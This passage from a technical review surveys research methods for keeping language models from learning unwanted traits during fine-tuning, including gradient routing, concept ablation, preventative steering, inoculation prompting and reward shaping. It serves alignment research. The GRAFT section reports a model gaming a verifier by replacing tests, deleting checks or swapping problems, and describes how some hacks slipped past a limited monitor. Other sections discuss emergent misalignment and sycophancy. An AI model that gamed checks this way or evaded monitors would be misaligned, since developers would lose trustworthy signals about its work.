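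The main reason to prefer routing to filtering is that routing is less sensitive to missed examples. If a filter misses a passage, the whole network trains on it. With routing, θ_F already handles the concept, so a missed passage should mostly strengthen θ_F, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted concept. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model without θ_F was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but nobody knows whether this continues in models a thousand times larger.

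They also trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labels as biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of 5 or 6% of the compute. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as after the erasure method RMU.

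### Routing with a faulty monitor

Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning, with reward hacking as the unwanted concept and a monitor to label it. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, θ_R and θ_F, to every layer. Responses that the monitor flags update only θ_F, with a doubled gradient, while other responses update both sets. The model also trains with θ_F switched off in a separate environment where it cannot hack. The monitor never changes the reward, so hacks it misses get no more reward than hacks it catches.

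In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. It returns a solution and the code that tests it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detects only the replaced test. With a penalty in the reward, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of responses, and a trainer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of responses during training. Deleting θ_F then reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero, and on a version of the task that doesn't allow hacking, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets of neurons learned from every response, deleting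 θ_F still left hacks in about 22% of responses, so the routing was necessary.

Absorption may have contributed little to this result. The model already earned full reward by replacing the test, so it could gain no more from hacks that the monitor would miss, and those never became common. Ward and colleagues also tried six small environments. In some of them, undetected hacks occurred throughout training, and GRAFT still suppressed them. But they looked for the sign of absorption that Shilov and colleagues had seen, a clear difference in size between the two groups' gradients, and did not find it.

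A supervised experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only 20% of the hacks had labels. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the GRAFT model produced none on 99 new tasks, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of them. Without that prompt, most methods, including the version without routing, hacked fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT's advantage in ordinary use is unclear. Each method had a single training run. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that won't hack when a user asks is not following instructions, which may be undesirable.

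GRAFT often improved performance on the intended task less than a reward penalty did. Unflagged responses update both sets of neurons, so some useful skill can end up in θ_F and be lost when θ_F is removed. If the full model comes to hack in every response, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Without practice with θ_F switched off, performance in two of the small environments fell to nearly zero. The monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, so the results may differ for the language model judges that developers are more likely to use. GRAFT also lets the full model keep hacking until training ends, so developers who use it on agents with access to real systems would have to contain that model during the run.

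## Removing or adding the concept in the forward pass

Gradient projection leaves the model's error on the training data in place. Changing the activations in the forward pass changes the model's predictions, and therefore the error and every gradient computed from it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training, while preventative steering and inoculation prompting add it. In each case the trainer undoes the change once training ends.

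### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe CAFT in three steps (kh4dien is a username). The first is to find candidate directions. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, record how its activations differ from the original model's, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Another is to rank the features of an SAE by several criteria and inspect the highest-ranked ones. The texts for this search come from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so the trainer doesn't need examples of the misbehaviour.

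In the second step, a person reads the texts on which each direction is most active and selects the directions that represent an unwanted concept. In the third, the trainer fine-tunes the original model while projecting these directions out of its activations. If they are the columns of a matrix V, the model computes

$$\tilde h = (I - P)\,h, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

and the later layers read h̃ in place of h. The finished model runs without the projection.

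The backward pass goes through the same projection, so the layers below receive the gradient (I − P)∇ℓ(h̃). This has the same form as a projected gradient, but the loss is now ℓ(h̃), so predictions that relied on the concept no longer fit the training data. The later layers also cannot learn to use the concept. If a later weight matrix reads h̃ directly, its gradient is g h̃ᵀ, where g is the gradient at its output. Multiplying this by a removed direction v gives g(h̃·v), which is zero because h̃ has no component along v. Under gradient projection, h keeps that component, and the later weights receive their usual gradient. (Adam's rescaling can make CAFT's guarantee inexact, as it does for gradient projection.)

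Suppose the correct answer is s = ±1, and an unwanted cue c always equals s in the training data. The activation represents the cue three times as strongly as the evidence for s, so the output is y = p·s + q·3c. The weights p and q start at zero, and training minimises (s − y)²/2. The gradient for q is three times the gradient for p, so ordinary training ends at p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, which fits the data perfectly. If a test reverses the cue, so that c = −s, the output is −0.8s and every answer is wrong.

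Gradient projection at this activation changes nothing, because p and q belong to the layers above it. Under CAFT, the cue is zero during training, so q gets no gradient and p grows to 1. When the cue returns after training, q is still zero and the model answers correctly. If q had started at 0.1 because the model already used the cue, it would have stayed at 0.1, so CAFT prevents new reliance on a concept but does not remove existing reliance.

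This works only if the model can fit the data in some other way. In the earlier example with y = a + 0.5b and a target of 1, both coordinates carry the trait. Removing a during training leaves an error that raises b to 2, compared with 0.4 in ordinary training, so the trait would be fully present afterwards.

### Three tasks for CAFT

kh4dien and colleagues first tested CAFT on emergent misalignment from insecure code. Some of the directions they selected were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. With principal components, CAFT produced misaligned answers 18 times less often than ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 times less often in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and the models still learned to write insecure code. SAE features also reduced misalignment, but less. The research paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation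 Fine-Tuning*, gives the overall reduction as tenfold, without worse performance on the training distribution.

To check whether CAFT had simply slowed learning, the researchers also trained ordinary models on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at any given rate of insecure code. The researchers also ablated either random directions or the highest-ranked directions without interpreting them. Selecting directions by their meaning worked better than both, so the human judgement in the second step helped.

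The other two tasks are multiple-choice problems with a misleading cue in every training example. In one, the model must complete a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically, but that pronoun's gender always matches a stereotype about the profession mentioned. In the other, the prompt contains two questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, with two sets of answers, and the model must learn which question to ignore. The tests reverse the correlation, so a model that has learned the wrong rule gets nearly everything wrong. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than principal components on these tasks.

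The method did not always succeed. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop version that used only SAE features, eliminated the gender cue completely but succeeded in only 10 of 16 versions of the two-question task. One failure in the later work involved a question about subject–verb agreement paired with one about pronouns. The researchers could not find features that separated the two concepts. Interpreting the directions also takes a lot of manual work, and automated interpretation was less reliable.

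### Leaks and a simpler baseline

kh4dien and colleagues warn that the removed subspace may be "leaky", meaning that the model can still learn the concept by some other route. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives some reason for concern, although its method penalises selected features and does not remove them. Misalignment came back during longer training, even when the researchers trained only the layers up to the one with the penalty and froze the rest. The later layers therefore did not have to learn a way around the block. Penalising a larger set of features suppressed the returning misalignment further, which suggests that the original set covered only part of the concept.

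A much simpler defence against emergent misalignment is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so early stopping avoids misalignment in most cases and keeps over 90% of task performance. For models available only through an API, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Global settings such as training length and learning rate can apparently target the unwanted behaviour when a model learns it at a different time from the wanted behaviour.

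The comparison with training on fewer examples suggests that CAFT has benefits beyond those of early stopping, at least for the two models in that experiment. But early stopping needs no interpretability work, so it makes sense to try it first. kh4dien and colleagues say that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better for emergent misalignment, and present CAFT as an option when such data isn't available.

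### Preventative steering

A reader who commented on CAFT pointed out that Anthropic's work on persona vectors does the apparent opposite and gets a similar result. In preventative steering, the trainer adds the persona vector v to the activation at every token during fine-tuning:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \varepsilon v$$

The number ε sets the strength.

The example with y = a + 0.5b shows why this can prevent learning. If the vector adds ε to a, the output during training is a + ε + 0.5b. With a and b at zero and ε = 1, the output already equals the target of 1. The error is zero, so training changes neither a nor b, and the trait is absent when the vector is removed.

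With ε = 2, the output starts at 2 and the error is −1. Training now pushes both coordinates down until a + 0.5b = −1, so the model ends with less of the trait than it started with. Training ends at a + 0.5b = 1 − ε, whatever the starting point. A model that starts with the trait at a level of 1 would therefore lose it with ε = 1.

Grant and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they steered at layer 20 of 28 during three passes through the "evil" data. The trained model's trait score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. They then repeated the training from a model that was already "evil". Steering lowered the final score by 8.9 points at ε = 0.5, 61.0 at ε = 2 and 88.4 at ε = 9, compared with further training without steering. At every strength, this reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that steering had prevented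 in the original model. As in the example, the final level of the trait depended on ε and hardly at all on the starting model.

### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can supply the trait without access to activations. Two groups independently developed this idea and published it under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the prompt, the model answered other questions in English but often still in capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals had the opposite effect.

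The same group used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and a dataset of odd artistic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

Whether a prompt works depends on its content. A prompt about code with subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to associate invented personas with capitals or Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations prevented the model from learning the trait only after it had learned the association, which supports the view that a prompt works by bringing out the trait.

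*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four other kinds of data: programming solutions that hard-code the expected result, restaurant reviews with a spurious link to ambiance, sycophantic mathematics tutoring, and toxic replies from Reddit. Suitable prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four. When Qwen2-7B trained only on hard-coded solutions, two of the four prompts left it better at solving problems correctly than it was before training, presumably because it still learned to write valid code.

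They also propose a simple model of the effect. Let T be the strength of a trait and T* its level in the training data. If training under the prompt reaches T*, and a fraction k of the change carries over to use without the prompt, then

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\big(T^* - T_{\text{prompted}}\big)$$

T_before and T_after are trait levels measured without the prompt, and T_prompted is the untrained model's trait level with the prompt. Suppose the data has a trait level of 80, and the untrained model shows 10 without the prompt and 70 with it. With k = 1, training under the prompt raises the trait from 10 to 20, while ordinary training would raise it to 80.

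The formula implies that prompts which bring out the trait more strongly should protect better. In four of the five cases the researchers tested, the correlation between trait strength and protection was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the behaviour in the untrained model, so the test was uninformative. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, measured values of k were close to 1.

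The formula also predicts that a prompt will hinder the learning of wanted traits that it happens to strengthen. Asking for brief answers kept the GPT-4.1 mini model from becoming brief but let it become playful. A prompt meant to block playfulness but let the model learn empathy blocked both, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

Small changes in wording can matter too. In the tutoring data, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to. In preliminary runs, protection also seemed to weaken during longer training, perhaps because the model stops treating the prompt as it did at first. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misalignment in their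 protected models.

### Steering and prompting on the same data

Grant and colleagues compared steering and prompting at settings that reduced harmless learning by a similar amount. To find these settings, they converted the "evil" answers to capital letters and chose, for each method, a setting at which the model learned about half of the habit of writing in capitals. They chose steering at ε = 2 and a set of three malicious prompts, one drawn at random for each example. The capital-letter figures below come from this calibration, and the other rows use the ordinary "evil" data.

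| | No defence | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Letters in capitals after training | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Effect on a model already "evil" | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Loss per token before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Gradient cosine before training | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | +0.0023 |

The third row gives the difference from further training without a defence. The gradient cosine is the average cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which training pushes the activations at layer 20. A positive value means training strengthens the trait along the vector.

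The two defences protect the original model about equally well, but neither is very selective at these settings, since both also block about half of a harmless habit, writing in capitals. Stronger settings nearly eliminate the trait but also remove most of the capitals. On the capital-letter data, steering at ε = 3 left 11.5% of letters in capitals, and a single fixed prompt left 2.4%. Larger prompt banks protect less. On the ordinary "evil" data, the trait score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

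How selectively prompting works also depends on seemingly minor training details. Grant and colleagues repeated the Spanish experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using translations of harmless answers. When they computed the loss on all tokens, including the prompt, the Spanish prompt preserved only 35% of the learning of capitals. Computing the loss on only the response tokens raised this to 92%, and the full recipe of Tan and colleagues raised it to 98%. The same recipe preserved only 58% when the model itself had written the Spanish answers. They could not reproduce the reverse result, in which a prompt about capitals leaves Spanish intact.

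The near tie between steering and prompting also doesn't hold for every model. After calibration on each model, prompting was far better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a trait score of 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering) and on Qwen3-4B (2.2, compared with 42.2). The two were again close on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at 64.1 for prompting and 62.5 for steering.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering and prompting differ most on traits the model already has, and the formula from Wichers and colleagues offers an explanation. If a model is already as malicious as its data, a malicious prompt can hardly raise the trait further, so T_prompted is about equal to T* and training changes little. Steering can push the activations well beyond the level in the data. Prompts did have some effect on a milder model with a starting score of 34.3. Further training without a defence lowered the score to 30.3, single fixed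 prompts lowered it to 25.5 on average, and steering lowered it to 2.1.

### The loss along the vector

The loss and the gradient cosine are closely related. Write the total loss as a function L(ε) of the steering strength. A small increase dε moves the activation at every token by v·dε, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L^\top v$$

The push is the negative gradient, so more steering lowers the loss when the pushes along v have a positive sum and raises it when the sum is negative. At a minimum between the two, the sum is zero. In the example with a and b at zero, L(ε) = (1 − ε)²/2 and the push along v is 1 − ε, so the minimum is at ε = 1.

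In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the loss on the "evil" data was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the gradient cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The cosine gives every token equal weight, so its sign change doesn't exactly match the loss minimum, but the two were never more than 0.41 apart across 44 combinations of vectors, data and prompts. With the malicious prompts, the minimum moved to ε = 0.25 because the prompts had already supplied some of what the vector would otherwise add.

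At ε = 2, steering is well past the minimum. The vector adds more of the trait than the data contains, so training shifts the model in the opposite direction. When the vector was removed after training, the model's activations were 7.0 units further from the "evil" side than the original model's. Ordinary training had moved them 5.7 units toward that side, and training with the prompts had moved them 2.2 units toward it.

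### Changing the gradient under a defence

If steering worked only by reversing the gradient's push along v, removing that part of the gradient should cancel steering's protection. Grant and colleagues tested this by combining each defence with the gradient changes they had also tested alone. After one pass through the data, the trait scores were as follows, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training.

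| Component along the persona vector | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Removed | 43.2 | 1.1 |
| Forced against the trait | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced towards the trait | 91.5 | 90.7 |

Removing the component weakened the defence provided by steering, raising the trait score from 23.6 to 43.2, but about 70% of steering's original reduction remained. Removing it had no effect on the defence provided by prompting. Forcing the component towards the trait overcame both defences, but also reduced coherence to 64.3 with steering and 44.1 with prompting.

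So the reversed push explains only part of how steering works. This is less surprising given that steering changes the gradient in many directions. A single direction accounted for 65% of the squared size of that change, but its cosine with the persona vector was only 0.25. At most about 8% of the whole change lay along the persona vector. In the earlier example, steering removes the error that pushes on both a and b, and deleting the push on a would not bring back the push on b.

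Prompting changes the gradient more diffusely. To test whether prompting is equivalent to steering with a different vector, the researchers measured how the prompts shift the average activation at each layer, then added those shifts during training in place of the prompts. This also protected the model, which ended with a trait score of 13.0. But the resulting gradient was less similar to the prompted gradient than an ordinary gradient was (average cosines of 0.43 and 0.67), so steering, at least in this form, doesn't reproduce what a prompt does.

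### Testing a vector before training

Measuring the gradient cosine takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred texts, so a trainer can use it to test a vector before training. Grant and colleagues used it to predict whether the vector for one trait would protect against another. Adding the "evil" vector made the gradient update push against both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector made it push against sycophancy only.

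The training results confirmed this. With sycophantic training data, the "evil" vector at ε = 5 lowered the trait score from 94.1 to 59.2. With "evil" training data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered it only from 91.7 to 81.4.

For hallucination, the prediction was correct in one model and misleading in another. In Qwen3-4B, training on hallucinated answers already pushed slightly against the hallucination vector, so steering had nothing to reverse. As predicted, steering failed, with a score of 98.5 compared with 99.2 without a defense, while prompting lowered the score to 56.3. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering did reverse the push, but even at ε = 9 it lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0, while prompting lowered it to 60.7. The prediction was wrong in the opposite direction for one model trained to answer in Spanish, where steering completely prevented learning although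 the cosine at that strength was still slightly positive.

A reversed push along the vector's own direction is weak evidence. When a random vector of the same length was added, training pushed back along it even more strongly than along the "evil" vector, but the model still learned 98% as much of the trait. Almost any large enough disturbance will raise the loss and create pressure to undo the disturbance. The measurement is more informative for a direction other than the added one, as in the comparison between evil and sycophancy. The size of the shift was also a poor predictor of how well a defence worked. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering shifted the cosine about seven times as far as prompting but protected much less.

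### How much does explaining away account for?

If a vector or prompt explains away the trait, adding it should lower the loss on the training data. Prompting lowers it from 3.703 to 3.358, while neutral prompts raise it to 3.831. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. This explanation also fits the older finding that an educational context prevents misalignment from insecure code, where that finding replicates.

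But a single malicious prompt also stopped the model from learning capital letters, which the prompt does not mention. The prompt should not have made capitals less surprising, so under explaining away the model should still have learned them. The model likely also learns to associate everything in the training answers with the prompt, and stops producing any of it when the prompt is removed. This would also help explain why one fixed prompt protects better than a varied bank of prompts, even though their gradient cosines are similar before training.

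Grant and colleagues found further evidence of such an association when they tested the models with a different system prompt from the one used in training. The trait score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 with steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 with prompting, but by only 6.7 points without a defence. Association can't be the whole explanation, though, because with prompts containing random facts or neutral instructions, the model still learned on average at least 95% as much of the trait as it did without them.

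Explaining away fits strong steering less well. At ε = 2 the vector raises the loss, and at higher strengths the loss rises further while the protection keeps improving. If lower loss protected the model, steering should work best near ε = 0.75, but the trained model scored 63.3 at ε = 1, where the loss is still below its undefended level. Overcorrection fits better, because the vector adds too much of the trait and training compensates by weakening it.

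The better evidence for overcorrection is that steering weakens traits the model already has and leaves its activations further from the "evil" side than before training. The rise in the loss is weak evidence by itself, since a random vector of the same length raises the loss almost as much, to 3.938. These loss figures are also averages over every token after the prompt, most of which are probably ordinary words. Grant and colleagues leave open how each defence changes the loss on the tokens that express the trait, which would test explaining away more directly.

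## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Most of the experiments above used different models, data and measures, so they don't show which method a trainer should choose for a given trait. Bhalla and colleagues used one pipeline, DPO on the public Dolci data, to compare filtering, steering, inoculation prompting and *reward shaping*, which subtracts a concept's score from the reward. They did not test gradient projection or probe penalties whose gradient passes through the probe.

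Bhalla and colleagues have a stake in the results because they work at Goodfire, which develops methods of this kind. Goodfire says it is building the study's techniques into Silico, its platform for model design. But the preference data and starting models are public, so other groups can check the findings.

Three of the methods change the same quantity, the z in the DPO loss −log σ(z). Reward shaping adds λ[s(y_c) − s(y_r)] to it, as shown earlier. With inoculation prompting, the model in training reads the prompt with an added request P for the trait, while the frozen reference model reads the original prompt. The two models are identical at the start, so z begins at

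$$z_0 = \beta\,[A(y_c) - A(y_r)], \qquad A(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, P) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where A(y) is the amount by which the request raises the log-probability of response y. Suppose β is 0.5 and the request raises the chosen response by 3 more than the rejected one. Then z begins at 1.5 instead of zero, and the gradient factor is 0.18 instead of 0.5, because the request already accounts for much of the preference. Steering does the same with an added vector in place of P.

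### Five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the methods on traits they had planted in the training data, so they knew each trait's cause. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, refusing to take a position on contested questions, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into answers. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the responses in the supervised data and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs. In the new pairs, the chosen response shows the trait and the rejected one answers the same question neutrally. They also altered the supervised data because DPO can hardly strengthen a trait that the model almost never shows, except at settings that damage the model's general abilities.

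The planting worked, and in the goblin experiment the model (Llama-3.1-8B) mentioned goblins in half of its answers to OLMES, a suite of benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and logic. Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the DPO stage with each of the four methods. All four could substantially reduce the planted traits, but filtering single tokens was less reliable than the others for every trait that does not consist of particular words.

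The detector's design helps explain this. For each trait, it uses a mean-difference direction and scores a response by its highest projection on any one token. This separated responses with and without the trait almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 or more, but a single telling word is enough for a high score. A token filter has to find every word from which the model could learn the trait. That is easy with goblins, but in a formal answer the filter might mask "henceforth" and leave long, stiff sentences from which the model still learns formality.

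The test was easier than a real case in that GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the detector's training texts, so the detector learned from nearly the same material it later had to recognise. It was harder in that the altered supervised data had already taught the model the trait before DPO began, so a method that only blocked learning during DPO could not return the trait to its level in an unaltered model. The researchers did not test filtering out whole examples, because they knew which pairs they had altered and removing those would just have restored ordinary training.

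### Five kinds of formatting

The next experiment used a fault that Dolci produces without any planting. After DPO, the model formats its answers much more heavily than before. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of five attributes at a time (bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables) and counted all five in the trained model's answers by searching for the characters. This avoids the need for a judge model. They report the result as recovery toward the rate before DPO:

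$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{DPO}} - r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{DPO}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If tables appear in 10% of answers before DPO, 50% after ordinary DPO and 20% after DPO with an intervention, recovery is 75%. A value above 100% means the model uses the attribute less than it did before DPO.

Each method was combined with several detectors, including mean differences, linear probes, SAE features and *attention probes*, which can also use the tokens before the one they score. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery and mostly preserved accuracy on OLMES, although the results depended heavily on the detector.

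This ranking favours unselective methods, because the score behind it averages an attribute's recovery over runs that targeted other attributes. A method that also removes tables and emoji when the trainer targets bold text scores well. That suits a developer who wants plain prose, but not one who wants fewer emoji and the same number of tables. Bhalla and colleagues found strong off-target effects for all the methods when they separated the targeted attribute from the other four.

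Linear probes were especially unselective, probably partly because of their training data. A probe for bold text was trained to score texts with bold above both plain texts and texts with em dashes. Its training data didn't include emoji, horizontal rules or tables as counterexamples, so it wasn't trained to ignore them. Responding to any feature that heavily formatted answers share would help it score most of its training examples correctly.

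The probes' training objective may also have mattered. The linear probes in the experiment learned to rank one text above another. On single tokens, the probe for bold text had an F1 score of 0.67 (F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the right tokens and flags few wrong ones). Another linear probe, trained on token labels, reached 0.85, but Bhalla and colleagues did not use it in the training runs. The attention probe, also trained on token labels, reached 0.93. So the experiment shows that linear probes trained to rank texts this way detect style in general, and a better training method might make them more selective.

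SAE features had smaller off-target effects, but they also reduced the targeted attribute less. Both results fit the feature splitting described earlier, since Bhalla and colleagues used only one feature per attribute. Using more features per attribute should make the method stronger, but the researchers did not test this in the formatting runs, so nobody knows how much less selective it would become.

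### Refusing harmful requests

DPO on Dolci also makes models comply with more harmful requests, as the audit predicted. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained three on Dolci and the largest, Tulu 3 70B, on a similar set of 337,000 pairs.

For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts and used the model from before DPO to score every response once. Filtering dropped the 5% of pairs that most clearly favoured compliance over refusal. Reward shaping used a negative λ, which strengthens refusal. Steering was applied to the 3 to 10% of pairs whose chosen response refused most clearly compared with the rejected one. It pushed the activations on these chosen responses away from refusal, so that the model would have to learn to refuse more strongly. The researchers dropped inoculation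 prompting from this experiment because it gave no consistent improvement.

The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses across several benchmarks, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7 / 88.8 | 12.0 / 89.6 | 9.0 / 90.0 | 7.4 / 88.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 98.8 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 19.7 / 97.6 |
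| Steering on chosen responses | 5.9 / 82.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 |
| Filtering | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 | 1.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 96.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in every model, and accuracy on OLMES stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that it is the only method that fairly consistently raises refusal of harmful requests without raising refusal of harmless ones. Their figures support the claim about harmful requests, but three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than they had before DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering did nearly as well on safety.

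Filtering looks better in this table than in their summary of it. All four filtered models gave no more harmful responses than before DPO and answered more of the harmless requests. A developer who cares about both might well prefer filtering. The result also agrees with Xiao and Aranguri's success in removing mislabelled pairs from the OLMo 2 data, although Aranguri is an author of both studies.

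Filtering more than halved the harmful responses of OLMo 3 7B compared with the model before DPO. This is a stronger effect than Bhalla and colleagues' description suggests, since they say filtering can block a behaviour, while reward shaping can also amplify one. Some of the remaining pairs presumably favour refusal, so removing the opposing pairs leaves data that trains the model to refuse more often.

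Reward shaping is stronger because it acts on both groups of pairs. With λ = −5, a pair whose chosen response scores 2 standard deviations lower for refusal gets an offset of +10. Its gradient factor starts at 0.00005, which has almost the same effect as filtering out the pair. A pair whose chosen response scores 2 standard deviations higher gets an offset of −10, and its factor stays close to 1 until the model's own preference for the refusal approaches 10, long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped learning from the pair.

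The size of the gaps between the methods is uncertain because the researchers tuned the methods to different degrees. For the two small models, they tried three filtering strengths, four values of λ and twelve combinations of steering settings. The strongest filtering and the strongest λ worked best, so even stronger settings might have improved either method. For the two large models, they tried only one setting per method, except for steering on Tulu 3 70B, where they tried two.

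### Steering the rejected response instead

Steering on chosen responses hardly helped Tulu 3 70B. Across the models, it also caused the weakening of the refusal direction mentioned earlier, plausibly because the model had to produce refusals while the vector pushed it toward compliance, and it could do so by depending less on that direction. The weakening appeared when the researchers later steered the trained models toward compliance, the same push the models had learned to withstand in training.

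Bhalla and colleagues then steered on rejected responses that were refusals. If the vector already makes the refusal unlikely, the model satisfies the preference without changing its weights, so it learns little from the pair. (The main text calls this positive steering, but the appendix lists a strength of −10, and negative strengths make refusals less likely.) In Tulu 3 70B, this version lowered harmful responses from 19.7% to 8.8%, and the model answered 98.8% of harmless requests, more than with any other method. The refusal direction also kept more of its influence.

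The two versions of steering use the same vector. In one, the weights have to counteract the vector, while in the other, the vector produces part of the effect that the weights would otherwise have to produce. Only the second version fits the idea of explaining away.

### Behaviours tied to one kind of prompt

The audit of Dolci also found four behaviours that occur mainly with particular prompts. Bhalla and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 new prompts for each behaviour. For physics, they wrote questions with nonsensical equations and scored how much the model praised the user. For knowledge of benchmarks, they described a benchmark without naming it and checked whether the model could name it. The last column gives the best result from the methods they tried, and lower is better throughout.

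| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks named correctly | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) |
| Questionable fan fiction, content score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) |
| Invented links on sensitive subjects | 37 | 412 | 354 (filter for links) |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it undid just 15% of the increase DPO caused. Reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in praise for physics questions, but with 100 prompts this could be due to chance.

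Two runs of the benchmark experiment give an idea of the noise. In one, the researchers removed the relevant cluster of prompts. In the other, they added 5 to z for pairs in that cluster, which has nearly the same effect because it lowers the initial gradient factor from 0.5 to 0.007. The first model named 28% of the benchmarks and the second named 23%, so a difference of five percentage points probably means little here. Neither run shows a clear improvement over ordinary DPO.

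The result for links is more informative about why these interventions fail. The filter removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained web addresses, or 3.75% of the data, and the model still invented almost ten times as many links as before DPO. Something other than the links must cause the habit, perhaps a general preference for long answers that look well researched. Similarly, Rosser and Lee deleted the bold formatting from their data, and the model kept using it. The fan fiction has another possible explanation, because the supervised data contained a larger cluster of such stories and the model had learned the habit before DPO began.

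Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to correlated concepts. A model can't easily learn to flatter people only about physics, so flattery becomes tied to how it answers in general, and correcting a few hundred pairs cannot undo that.

### Too little signal to reshape

Sycophancy in general was even harder to change. On 15 tasks that measure it, the model already scored high before DPO, and ordinary DPO made little difference. Strengthening reward shaping only brought sycophancy back to about its level before DPO. At very large strengths, accuracy on OLMES fell while sycophancy stayed the same. Apart from the physics cluster, the researchers found hardly any clearly sycophantic responses in the preference data.

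Reward shaping works through the difference s(y_c) − s(y_r), which is zero when both responses in a pair are equally sycophantic, whatever the value of λ. For such pairs, a large λ mostly magnifies small errors in the scores, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

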